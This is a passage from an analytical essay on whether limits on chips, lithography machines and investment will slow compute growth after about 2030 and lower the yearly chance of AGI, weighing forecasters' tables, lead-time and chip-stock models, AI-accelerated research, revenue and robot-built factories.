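The table puts the converted forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance before 2030 | Yearly chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, October 2026 | Transformative AI or AGI | 15% | 11% in 2030–2035 |
| Nesov, 2025 | AGI | 4%, then 12% in 2028–2029 | 8% on average in 2030–2044, higher at first |
| Nesov, revised | AGI | 10% from 2028 | 10% until 2032, then "notably lower" |
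| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 24% | 13% in 2030–2034, then 4.5% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | 20% from mid-2027 | 4% on average until 2070 |

The forecasts with figures for the early 2030s place many of the likely dates just after 2030, although "by 2030 or much later" suggests that few fall there. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2030, Todd's numbers imply an even chance of it by the end of 2035, and Nesov's 2025 numbers imply the same by 2038 or a little sooner. Halstead gives an even chance of an automated coder by January 2035.

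Uncertainty about when the slowdown will come explains some of this. In the earlier example, the yearly chance dropped from 9% to 3% in an unknown year between 2029 and 2033. Averaged across those possible years, the yearly chance is 8.6% for 2027–2029 and 4.2% for 2030–2035, so a drop of two-thirds looks like a drop of about half. Nesov similarly argued that if companies don't finish the very large training systems he expected in 2028–2029, they will probably finish them a little later, which moves some probability from the end of the decade into the early 2030s.

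Delays probably matter more. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its present rate. If Todd's yearly chance of AGI stayed at 15% for two years after 2029 and then fell by two-thirds, the chance of AGI arriving in 2030–2035 would still be about 25%, close to his 30%. Longer delays between an automated coder and AGI would have a similar effect. Halstead's forecast gives equal probability to four cases, in which this gap is at most two years, at most five, at most ten, or has no upper limit.

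AGI may also be close by 2030, as Todd's medium scenario assumes. For his yearly chance of AGI to be 11% while effective compute grew only 2.25x a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute would have to be a little more than twice as likely to produce AGI as before. That is plausible if AI can already do month-long software tasks by then, but it is a judgement about how near AGI is, which the scaling-window argument does not provide.

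These explanations lead to different expectations for the years after 2035. If delays are the main reason, most of the fall in the yearly chance of AGI is still to come, as in Nesov's revised forecast and Halstead's. If AGI is close, the yearly chance might not fall much until developers had failed for several years to reach it. Todd's long scenario, in which the world looks fairly normal for decades, fits better with a later fall. At a yearly chance of 11%, the 30% he leaves for after 2035 would halve by the end of 2041, or by about 2049 at 5%.

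## The objection that growth will taper rather than stall

Someone can accept every limit described so far and still doubt that a window closes around 2030, because the limits bind at different times. Packaging held back AI chips in 2024 and memory does so in 2026. Lithography machines will probably be next, around 2028, and companies may run short of researchers in the early 2030s. Each shortage eases, at least partly, once buyers pay enough. The financial news service Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that Dylan Patel compared this to a game of "whack-a-mole". Growth would dip when a new shortage appeared and partly recover as spending eased it. Growth would therefore decline over ten or fifteen years, with no single date separating fast growth from slow.

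More spending could do a lot to expand chip production, because chip factories are cheap compared with what AI companies already spend. According to 80,000 Hours, TSMC invested about $150 billion over the last five years, or $30 billion a year. Worldwide AI investment in 2026 is about $1 trillion, so 3% of it would double TSMC's annual investment. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes the same comparison and concludes that Nvidia could pay for entire new generations of factories itself.

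Suppliers can also learn from a shortage. A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* pointed out that TSMC is short of factory space in 2026 and 2027, but can see the demand and should avoid another shortage in 2028 and 2029. The commenter added that Google and others could fill the gap if Nvidia fell behind, and expected growth to stay exponential but slower.

However, several shortages don't combine to produce a smooth decline, because a data centre needs all of its power, memory and processors, and whichever is scarcest limits growth. Once spending has relieved the shortages that can be eased quickly, the slowest to ease remains. Nesov replied to the commenter that this will be EUV machines, which factory space can't replace. Chip output could therefore still slow quite suddenly. Delays are a better argument for a taper, because capacity takes time to build, the compute stock slows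 later than chip output, and AI progress slows later than compute.

### How long it takes to build more compute

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a September 2025 article for Epoch AI that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer. For each scale of investment, they estimated the lead time between deciding to build capacity and having it in use.

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
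|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Between the first row and the last, investment grows about 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four or five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

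Longer lead times slow growth because investors prefer to commit in steps, and they have to wait for each step to be built before they can see what it earns. Nobody knows whether the right amount to invest in AI is billions of dollars or tens of trillions. The second phase of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, needed almost $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion, and investors could lose most of it. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and look at the returns before deciding on the next.

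In a 2025 podcast discussion, Sevilla and Edelman added that investors often handle this uncertainty by assuming that recent growth will last another year or two. That works for short projects. If demand grows 2.2x a year, someone buying chips six months ahead has to believe demand will be 1.5 times as large when the chips arrive, while someone starting a factory that takes five years to build has to believe it will be about 50 times as large.

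Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster until about 2035.

A five-year delay is plausible even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, because the delays at each step accumulate. Suppose OpenAI expands 2.2x at each step, the first step takes a year, and later steps lengthen by one year for every tenfold increase so far. Reaching $1 trillion then takes 9.3 years instead of 5.3, which roughly matches their date. Annual growth in the value of OpenAI's compute slows gradually, from 2.2x in the first year to about 1.3x by late 2034.

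Edelman and Ho are more confident that lead times will rise than about how much. Their best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but they also write that lead times might rise by only four months "instead of 8 months". In the calculation above, a rise of eight months would give a trillion-dollar cluster in mid-2033, and a rise of four months would give one in early 2032.

OpenAI and Anthropic are still multiplying their spending on compute every year. Long lead times slow growth only if investors wait for the results of one project before paying for the next. If they pay for several overlapping projects, new capacity can arrive every year however long each project takes. Anthropic's lenders did this when they financed data centres before its revenue jumped. Edelman and Ho mention other ways to save time. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before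 they have funding, and better forecasts of what a model will earn would let investors commit sooner.

Chip suppliers have been more cautious. Memory makers, for example, waited for prices to rise before building new factories. The lead-time model therefore seems to describe the chip industry better than the AI developers it was written about.

### The stock slows later than chip output

Even a sudden slowdown at the factories would reach developers gradually, because they use the whole stock of chips, not just the latest year's output. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the computing power of new chips at 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the stock at about 3.3x a year since 2022. A mild taper has already begun, as the stock's growth slows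 towards that of output. The stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6x in the latest year Epoch AI covers.

Suppose output and the stock have both been growing 2.5x a year for a long time. If the latest year's output is 1 unit, the stock is 1.67 units. Output growth then drops abruptly to 1.5x. Factories add 1.5 units the next year, so the stock grows 1.90x, to 3.17 units. The year after, they add 2.25 units, and the stock grows 1.71x.

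The table continues this example. It also shows a larger drop, to output growth of 1.2x, with and without owners retiring chips after five years.

| Year after the drop | Output grows 1.5x, no chips retired | Output grows 1.2x, no chips retired | Output grows 1.2x, chips retired after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90x | 1.72x | 1.71x |
| 2 | 1.71x | 1.50x | 1.49x |
| 3 | 1.62x | 1.40x | 1.37x |
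| 4 | 1.58x | 1.34x | 1.29x |
| 5 | 1.55x | 1.31x | 1.20x |

Growth in the stock does taper, but the taper is short. In the first column, more than half of the eventual slowdown, measured in orders of magnitude, happens in the first year, and about three-quarters happens within two years.

Retired chips hardly matter while the stock is growing fast. If the stock triples every year, chips more than five years old make up less than half a percent of it. Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips typically provides less than half of the company's total installed computing power about four years after its introduction. After growth slows, old chips make up a larger share of the stock. By the fifth year in the last column, retired chips offset 40% of the new ones.

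This explains the two stages in Nesov's forecast. If output growth slows in 2028, the fifth year is 2032, when he expects chip retirements to catch up and the main slowdown to begin. The date depends on how long owners keep their chips, and they would probably run old ones longer if chips stayed scarce and they could spare the electricity.

### Progress slows later than compute

In a reply to *Slowdown After 2028*, Greenblatt estimates that AI progress would become obviously slower only two or three years after compute growth slowed. Part of the delay is practical. To use a much larger cluster, developers have to build the infrastructure, find enough suitable data and avoid ruining an expensive training run, so some benefits of the last big expansion would arrive after it had ended.

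Greenblatt also guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff. One of his reasons was that companies would make better use of their existing staff and chips if they weren't constantly absorbing more.

A later estimate suggests a quicker response. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit research on new capabilities to a fixed share of their compute. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters. A company whose compute was growing 4x a year would need about a year to make up the loss.

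Larsen and Dean seem to assume less momentum than Greenblatt does. If progress had two or three years of momentum, a cut in 2027 would barely delay an intelligence explosion that their colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect so soon. Neither estimate is based on an experiment, and a sudden cut might disrupt research more than slower growth would. A reasonable range for the delay is one to three years.

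### How quickly forecasters expect compute to slow

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the main support for a gradual slowdown in compute growth, but the group's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) is an awkward source for this. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, so any slowdown after the agreement would be partly deliberate. Without the agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario, so the group evidently doesn't think limits on compute would prevent that.

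80,000 Hours calculates that even if ASML made as many chipmaking machines as it could, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029, which it describes as consistent with the forecast in *AI 2040*. With chips improving 30% a year, computing power would grow a little over 50% a year. 80,000 Hours thinks two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, describes the slowdown in more detail and says it follows the AI Futures Project's then-unpublished work. Growth in worldwide AI compute falls from 3.4x a year historically to about 2.2x today and 1.25x by 2031. It forecasts that the total will rise from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. The AI Futures Project had previously forecast 435 GW by 2030, and Europe 2031 lowered this mainly because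 of the shortage of EUV machines.

These figures measure compute by the electricity it uses. If chips also do 30% more work per watt each year, compute grows about 2.9x a year now and 1.6x a year in 2031.

For the chip stock to follow this smooth path, growth in chip output would have to slow sharply almost at once. Between 2026 and 2031, yearly additions net of retired chips would rise from 36 GW (a 30 GW stock growing 2.2x) to 74 GW (a stock growing 1.25x to reach 370 GW). That is only about 15% a year, whereas output measured in gigawatts has recently grown about 1.9x a year. The forecast may be too low, since 74 GW is well below what the EUV machines could support. If so, fast growth would last longer and the eventual drop could be steeper.

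The group's earlier forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock of AI chips would grow 2.25x a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. At that rate, it would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, and perhaps 16 million were running. But growth was fast over this period, so the result is little evidence of whether the group can predict a slowdown.

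OpenAI's planned growth also slows. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. Wccftech's *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030* gives OpenAI's later goal. Going from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 would require growing only about 1.4x a year. This is weak evidence of a limit, because companies often haven't yet planned most of what they will build several years from now.

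### What growth settles at, and whether there is a bust first

Replies to Nesov's 2025 post also suggested a milder slowdown. He had projected that compute would grow 1.4x a year once funding stopped rising, while one commenter expected about 1.56x. Nesov largely came to agree, based on a different calculation. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later a big technology company could spend roughly $80 billion a year. He assumed that by 2050 the largest AI companies' yearly budgets would likewise be about three times the cost of the biggest projects of the late 2020s, and that one training system could use up two years' budget. The largest system would then cost about six times as much as in 2028, which contributes growth of a little under 1.1x a year on top of the 1.4x from better chips.

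But the path Nesov expected to that average is closer to a stall than a taper. He predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", in which many AI companies would fail, followed by faster growth from a lower level. He assumed that AI would disappoint its investors, which is less likely now than it seemed in 2025, though still possible if revenue growth slows.

Falling prices could soften a funding slowdown. If chip companies lost their high profit margins and this made data centres 30–60% cheaper over five years, each dollar would buy 7–20% more compute each year, on top of ordinary improvements in chips. After those five years, prices would stop falling for this reason. Nesov later estimated that Nvidia's margin was only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, so the likely effect is near or below the bottom of that range.

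Lower prices help only when money is the limit. If the supply of ASML's machines limits how many chips can be made, a price cut doesn't produce more chips, and Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while buyers are competing for supply.

Another commenter thought the slowdown could be worse than Nesov's numbers implied. If spending on chips stopped growing, chip companies would stop increasing their research budgets, and chips might improve much more slowly. Nesov replied that new chip technology takes many years to develop, so research paid for in the 2020s might still improve chips in the 2030s. He didn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

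### A longer taper and a later date for AGI

Sevilla and Edelman expected a more gradual slowdown than in most of these forecasts. They assumed scaling would continue until 2030, though they were unsure how long it would last. After that, growth in compute might slow radically, or automation might earn enough to pay for further growth. They expected that around 2034 or 2035 AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a person. Edelman gave a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050.

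Sevilla based the 2034 date on a rough calculation. He guessed that after 2030, AI would need about 100 times more compute, which is about half the orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought developers might achieve this by 2034 even with a slower build-out. Training compute would have to grow 3.2x a year for four years. If ASML's machines limited growth to 1.6x a year, training compute would rise less than sevenfold by 2034 and wouldn't reach a 100-fold increase until about 2040. Developers could shorten the wait somewhat by giving training a larger share of their compute.

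The speed of the taper could move this forecast by about six years. The dates now look late, because AI has progressed faster than Sevilla and Edelman expected. They thought AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, within five years, and it did so in November 2026.

### How slow a taper would have to be

A defender of the scaling-window argument can accept nearly all of this objection. If the yearly chance of AGI depends on how many orders of magnitude of effective compute developers add that year, then slower growth lowers the chance even if the slowdown is gradual, though the chance falls later and more smoothly than it would after a sudden stall.

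That reply works only if the chance per order of magnitude doesn't rise enough to cancel the slowdown. The next table covers the two forecasters from the earlier examples. One gives every further order of magnitude the same chance of producing AGI, which implies a yearly chance of 9.0% in 2030. The other is certain that AGI needs at most 12 orders of magnitude beyond the level at the start of 2027, which implies a yearly chance of 12.3% in 2030. In the table, growth in effective compute falls from 12x to 2.25x a year starting in 2031, either at once or by the same percentage each year for five or ten years.

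| Time growth takes to fall | Same chance per order of magnitude: 2031 | 2035 | 2040 | At most 12 orders of magnitude: 2031 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Five years | 7.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 11.2% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Ten years | 8.1% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% |

For the first forecaster, the yearly chance always ends up two-thirds lower, but if the taper were slow enough, the forecaster would have no more reason to single out 2030 than any other year. For example, if growth took 20 years to fall, the yearly chance would go from 9.0% in 2030 to 8.5% in 2031 and 6.9% in 2035.

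For the second forecaster, the yearly chance of AGI does not fall if growth tapers over ten years. Each year without AGI leaves fewer orders of magnitude in which it could still arrive, which at first raises the chance per order of magnitude by about 14% a year. Growth, measured in orders of magnitude, falls by only about 11% a year. With an eight-year taper, the two effects nearly cancel, and the yearly chance slips from 12.2% in 2031 to 11.0% in 2038. If the taper lasted more than about eight years, the argument would no longer give this forecaster a reason to expect the yearly chance to fall in the 2030s.

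The physical limits imply a slightly faster decline than that. In the stock example with output growing 1.5x, growth in compute, again measured in orders of magnitude, falls about 16% a year over four years. In Europe 2031's forecast it falls about 14% a year between 2026 and 2031. The lead-time model implies a much slower decline, only about 6% a year if each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute every year. That is slow enough to defeat the argument for the second forecaster. But the model doesn't cap the number of lithography machines, so it probably understates how fast growth would decline once they became scarce.

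A slowdown that began in chip factories around 2028 or 2029 would take until about 2034–2036 to have most of its effect on AI progress, if we add one to three years for algorithms to respond. The early 2030s would then be nearly as likely to produce AGI as the late 2020s, and the yearly chance would not clearly fall until around the mid-2030s. Halstead's forecast for an automated coder follows this pattern, with the yearly chance dropping more steeply after 2034.

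## Whether AI could remove the limits first

A taper only spreads the effect of the limits over more years, whereas premise 4 is about AI removing them. AI that falls short of AGI might do enough research, or earn enough money, to keep effective compute growing fast after 2030.

AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress a lot to make up for slower growth in compute. If compute grows only 1.5x a year after 2030, algorithms would have to improve 8x a year for effective compute to keep growing 12x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is nearly twice as fast as the usual estimate of 3x a year, and about five times as fast as the 1.5x a year that scarce compute might otherwise allow.

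If AI speeds up research before 2030 and AGI soon follows, AGI will have arrived inside the scaling window, which the argument already allows for. If AGI still hasn't arrived when growth in compute slows, the yearly chance of it arriving falls unless AI keeps progress fast.

AI could remove the limits by making discoveries with the chips developers already have, earning the money to build factories faster, or running robots that build the factories.

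### Can AI researchers make progress without more chips?

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments take compute. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Epoch AI made this objection precise with a standard economic formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out and then disputes:

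pace of software progress = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both relative to today. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, extra labour always helps. If ρ is negative, progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. For workers and machines in American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that with a value like that, AI-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. The table shows what the formula gives when compute stays fixed.

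| ρ | 10x the labour | 1,000x the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |

Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates also count more workers but not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of, which brings ρ closer to 0. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

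Forethought also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that compute matters only because experiments use it. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so developers have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

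For a rough calculation, suppose ρ is 0 and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. To keep algorithms improving 8x a year, research effort must then also grow 8x a year. With 1.5x more chips and 8x better algorithms, a company could run 12 times as many AI researchers each year. If it could also run 12 times as many useful experiments, research effort would grow 12x, which is more than enough. If only near-frontier experiments count and their number grows 1.5x, effort grows just 4.2x, and progress slows.

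The evidence on algorithms partly supports the sceptics. Some of the most valuable methods show little benefit in small experiments, so these can't replace all of the large ones. The past decade is also weaker evidence than Forethought suggests, because part of the measured algorithmic progress came from scaling up. Automated researchers would probably speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, but it is much less clear that they could keep it fast for many years.

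Forethought very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That increase would take more than four and a half years at 12x a year. A much smaller speedup would undermine the scaling-window argument, because AI only has to keep progress at about its present pace.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, considers recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. It has also helped the lab release models more often, though more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement.

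Faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount, either. In a note on AI's help to Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) points out that they also think, write, run experiments and talk to each other. The value of faster coding depends on how much coding matters to the research and whether it can replace any of the other work. In the simplest formula for combining these activities, if coding had a weight of 30%, ten times as much code would only double the value of the research.

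Evidence from Anthropic suggests that its models are improving faster than before. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews there and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that the overall pace of improvement has doubled, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

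Cotra estimates that a doubling implies researchers are working about ten times as fast as before. Training compute hasn't sped up as much, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight, which means researchers are working four to nine times as fast. They also reach harder problems sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

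Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is AI-driven progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

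The shift to reinforcement learning could explain part of this. Epoch AI found that across the industry, models trained to reason have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But that shift explains the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 better than it explains the past year at Anthropic.

Even a confirmed doubling would be weak evidence about what happens when chips run short. In the table above, ten times the labour speeds up software progress by 1.8x to 3.2x across all values of ρ. Cotra's estimates are compatible with nearly every row, including the one where progress can never exceed 5.7 times today's pace. A ceiling would be hard to see at this stage, so one could exist even though METR found that nothing it observed would prevent further acceleration, a finding Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *When AI Builds AI*,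 a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that new data may not settle whether progress will accelerate or plateau, because the two sides interpret the data using different assumptions about how research works.

METR's tests of individual research skills may be more useful. In their November report, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and are improving on tasks that are harder to score. But METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

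Judgement of this kind matters more when compute is scarce. A company with plenty of chips can try a thousand mediocre ideas and keep the best one, but a company short of chips has to pick good ideas before testing them. Forethought's case relies partly on AI designing much better experiments, and the failed evaluations suggest that AI couldn't yet do this in late 2026. AI could learn to do it before 2030, since models have overcome many similar weaknesses within a year or two.

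Automated AI research is the most serious threat to the scaling-window argument, but most forecasters who expect it to work expect it to work soon. If an automated coder arrives in 2028 and leads to AGI in 2029, the argument still holds. An automated coder that arrived in the early 2030s would damage it. Halstead gives a 20% chance that one arrives between 2030 and 2034, which is half of the probability he has not assigned to earlier years. In some of those cases, scarce compute might still hold back the automated researchers. In the others, the yearly chance of AGI would rise just as growth in compute slowed.

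### Revenue that pays for more factories

AI revenue pays for compute, and more compute makes AI worth more to customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd called this a flywheel. He thought its speed would depend on whether Anthropic could keep growing about 10x a year once it earned most of the industry's revenue.

80,000 Hours calculates that frontier AI revenue, now about $100 billion a year, will reach $10 trillion around 2030 if it keeps growing at its past rate. AI that earned that much could probably do most remote work. So the flywheel at full speed is mostly a way AGI might arrive by 2030.

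Much smaller sums could pay for more chip-making equipment. A hundred extra EUV machines would cost $30–40 billion, which AI companies could afford today. But more revenue would only slightly shorten the years ASML and its suppliers need to expand. New chip factories have lead times of four or five years, so money that arrives in 2029 would add little capacity before 2033.

Suppose chip factories have 700 EUV machines at the end of 2030, and huge revenue then somehow lets ASML double its production every year, from 100 machines in 2030. If chips also improved 30% a year, the computing power of new AI chips would grow 1.7x in 2031, 1.9x in 2032 and 2.1x in 2033. The slowdown would be shallower and shorter, but growth would still take more than three years to return to 2.5x a year. ASML currently plans to increase production by about 30% a year.

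Revenue might also stop growing when developers most need it. In what 80,000 Hours considers the strongest case against rapid progress, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stays poor at long, messy ones. Once customers had automated all the clearly defined tasks, revenue would level off, openly available models would drive down prices, and investment would slow. AGI would then probably not have arrived by 2030, and revenue would do little to fund further scaling afterwards. The possibility of continued revenue growth weakens the scaling-window argument less than the possibility of automated research does.

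### Robots that build the factories

Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* accepts the slowdown in compute and then describes how growth could recover:

1. Between 2028 and 2032, AI becomes able to automate its own next training cycle. It finds gaps in its abilities, writes training tasks to fill them and trains a new version, which takes weeks or months each time.
2. From about 2032, the world's compute grows much more slowly as old chips wear out and new ones remain scarce.
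3. Within two or three years of the first step, between 2030 and 2034, AI makes robots useful for most kinds of work. Demand soars and manufacturers convert their factories to make them.
4. The conversion takes another three to five years. By 2034–2039, an industry run by AI and robots can support as large a build-out of compute as human industry can.
5. If this industry doubles every year, its capacity grows 1,000-fold in ten years, by 2044–2050.
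6. Training cycles then run 1,000 times faster, and inventions that would have taken centuries take months.

People could disagree about whether the AI in the first step is already AGI. An AI that has to retrain for weeks to learn what a new employee picks up in an afternoon arguably falls short of doing almost all cognitive tasks as well as people. If it counts as AGI, AGI has arrived by 2032, and the robots affect only when superintelligence follows. If it doesn't count, the robots could produce a second peak in the probability of AGI.

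One forecaster gives every further order of magnitude of effective compute the same chance of producing AGI. If AGI has not already arrived, their chance of it arriving in a given year is 9.0% through 2030 and 3.0% after that. If the robot industry matches human industry at the start of 2037 and then doubles every year, while chips improve 30% a year and algorithms keep pace with compute, the yearly chance rises to 7.0% from 2037, ignoring delays. Seen from the start of 2027, the probability that AGI arrives in a particular year is then 6.8% for 2030, 1.8% for 2036 and 4.0% for 2037.

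The size of the peak depends on how fast the robot industry doubles.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly chance of AGI | Time for capacity to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6x | 7.0% | 10 years |
| 2 years | 1.8x | 4.5% | 20 years |
| 3 years | 1.6x | 3.7% | 30 years |
| 5 years | 1.5x | 3.0% | 50 years |

At five years, the second peak disappears, because robots then expand industry no faster than people would.

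Nesov assumes the one-year doubling time without deriving it. A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* noted that the robot industry has grown fivefold in 20 years, to about $50 billion, or one doubling every eight or nine years. Even the optimistic projections the commenter cited, of $2.5 trillion by 2035, imply a doubling only about every 19 months. AI chip output, measured in gigawatts, has recently doubled in about 13 months, but largely because chipmakers took capacity from phones and PCs. Robots would have to expand the whole supply chain, including its slowest parts. At the rate Dylan Patel forecasts for 2031, the world's stock of EUV machines would take about five years to double. Tireless workers could shorten that considerably, but two or three years seems a safer guess than one. At that pace, capacity would not grow 1,000-fold until sometime between 2054 and 2069.

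The conversion of factories could start sooner than Nesov expects if investors pay for mass production of robots before it is profitable. Another commenter thought they would, as they did with data centres. Nesov replied that AI data centres existed before ChatGPT, but spending reached a trillion dollars a year only some years after they had become profitable. He expects a similar delay before the robot industry is as large as car-making, which earns $2–3 trillion a year. Current demand gives little sign of an early start. According to figures quoted in the same discussion, China buys about 85% of humanoid robots, and roughly three-quarters of Chinese demand comes from education and research.

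The last step is also doubtful, because latency limits how far extra chips can shorten a training run. To run 1,000 times faster, a three-month run would have to finish in about two hours. Developers could use the extra compute to run many more experiments in parallel, which would help, but probably by much less than a factor of 1,000.

Nesov also assumes that AI might go a decade or more without a major new idea, however fast it reasons. One reader objected that this would be the longest such gap in computing since before the vacuum tube. Nesov answered that he finds it only "not too unlikely", and noted that transformers took more than 60 years to invent. Someone else replied that transformers would have been useless on earlier computers. If so, the delay came mostly from a lack of compute, and AI with far more compute in the 2030s might find the missing ideas well before robots had built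 anything.

Even on Nesov's dates, robots can't match human industry before 2034, so they wouldn't prevent the yearly chance of AGI from falling in the early 2030s. They do give a reason to doubt that the chance would stay low for decades afterwards. But the general-purpose robots that Nesov's third step requires depend on AI that is already close to AGI. If AI stalled at clearly defined tasks, nobody would have those robots, and the wait for AGI could last as long as the scaling-window argument suggests.

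## What would confirm or refute the argument

### Why the date of AGI is a weak test

The date when AGI arrives will be poor evidence for or against the scaling-window argument. Arrival in 2029 would fall inside the window. Arrival in 2034 would fit Todd's medium scenario, in which scaling slows gradually when AI is already close to AGI, and arrival in 2050 would fit the long wait that Aschenbrenner warned of.

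The argument makes some dates only slightly more likely than others. Two forecasters might both put the yearly chance of AGI at 9% through 2030, but one expects it to drop to 3% afterwards while the other expects it to stay at 9%. They agree about every year up to 2030, so AGI arriving in 2029 would not support one forecast over the other. The table shows what each forecaster expects if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030.

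| Outcome | Yearly chance drops to 3% | Yearly chance stays at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2034 | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| AGI arrives in 2050 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| No AGI by the end of 2034 | 89% | 69% |
| No AGI by the end of 2040 | 74% | 39% |

Arrival in 2050 would barely distinguish the two forecasts. A long wait without AGI is better evidence, but that evidence accumulates slowly. Someone who initially considered the forecasts equally likely would give the first one a 56% probability after four years without AGI and only 65% after ten. AGI also arrives only once, so there will be no further cases to test the forecasts against, and people who define it differently will disagree about whether it has happened.

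The premises are easier to test because most of them concern things people already measure, and the main answers should come by about 2033. A fair test needs dates and numbers fixed in advance, because phrases such as "much beyond 2030" and "decreases substantially" would let a proponent move the window a few years later if growth continued.

### How fast compute was growing in late 2026

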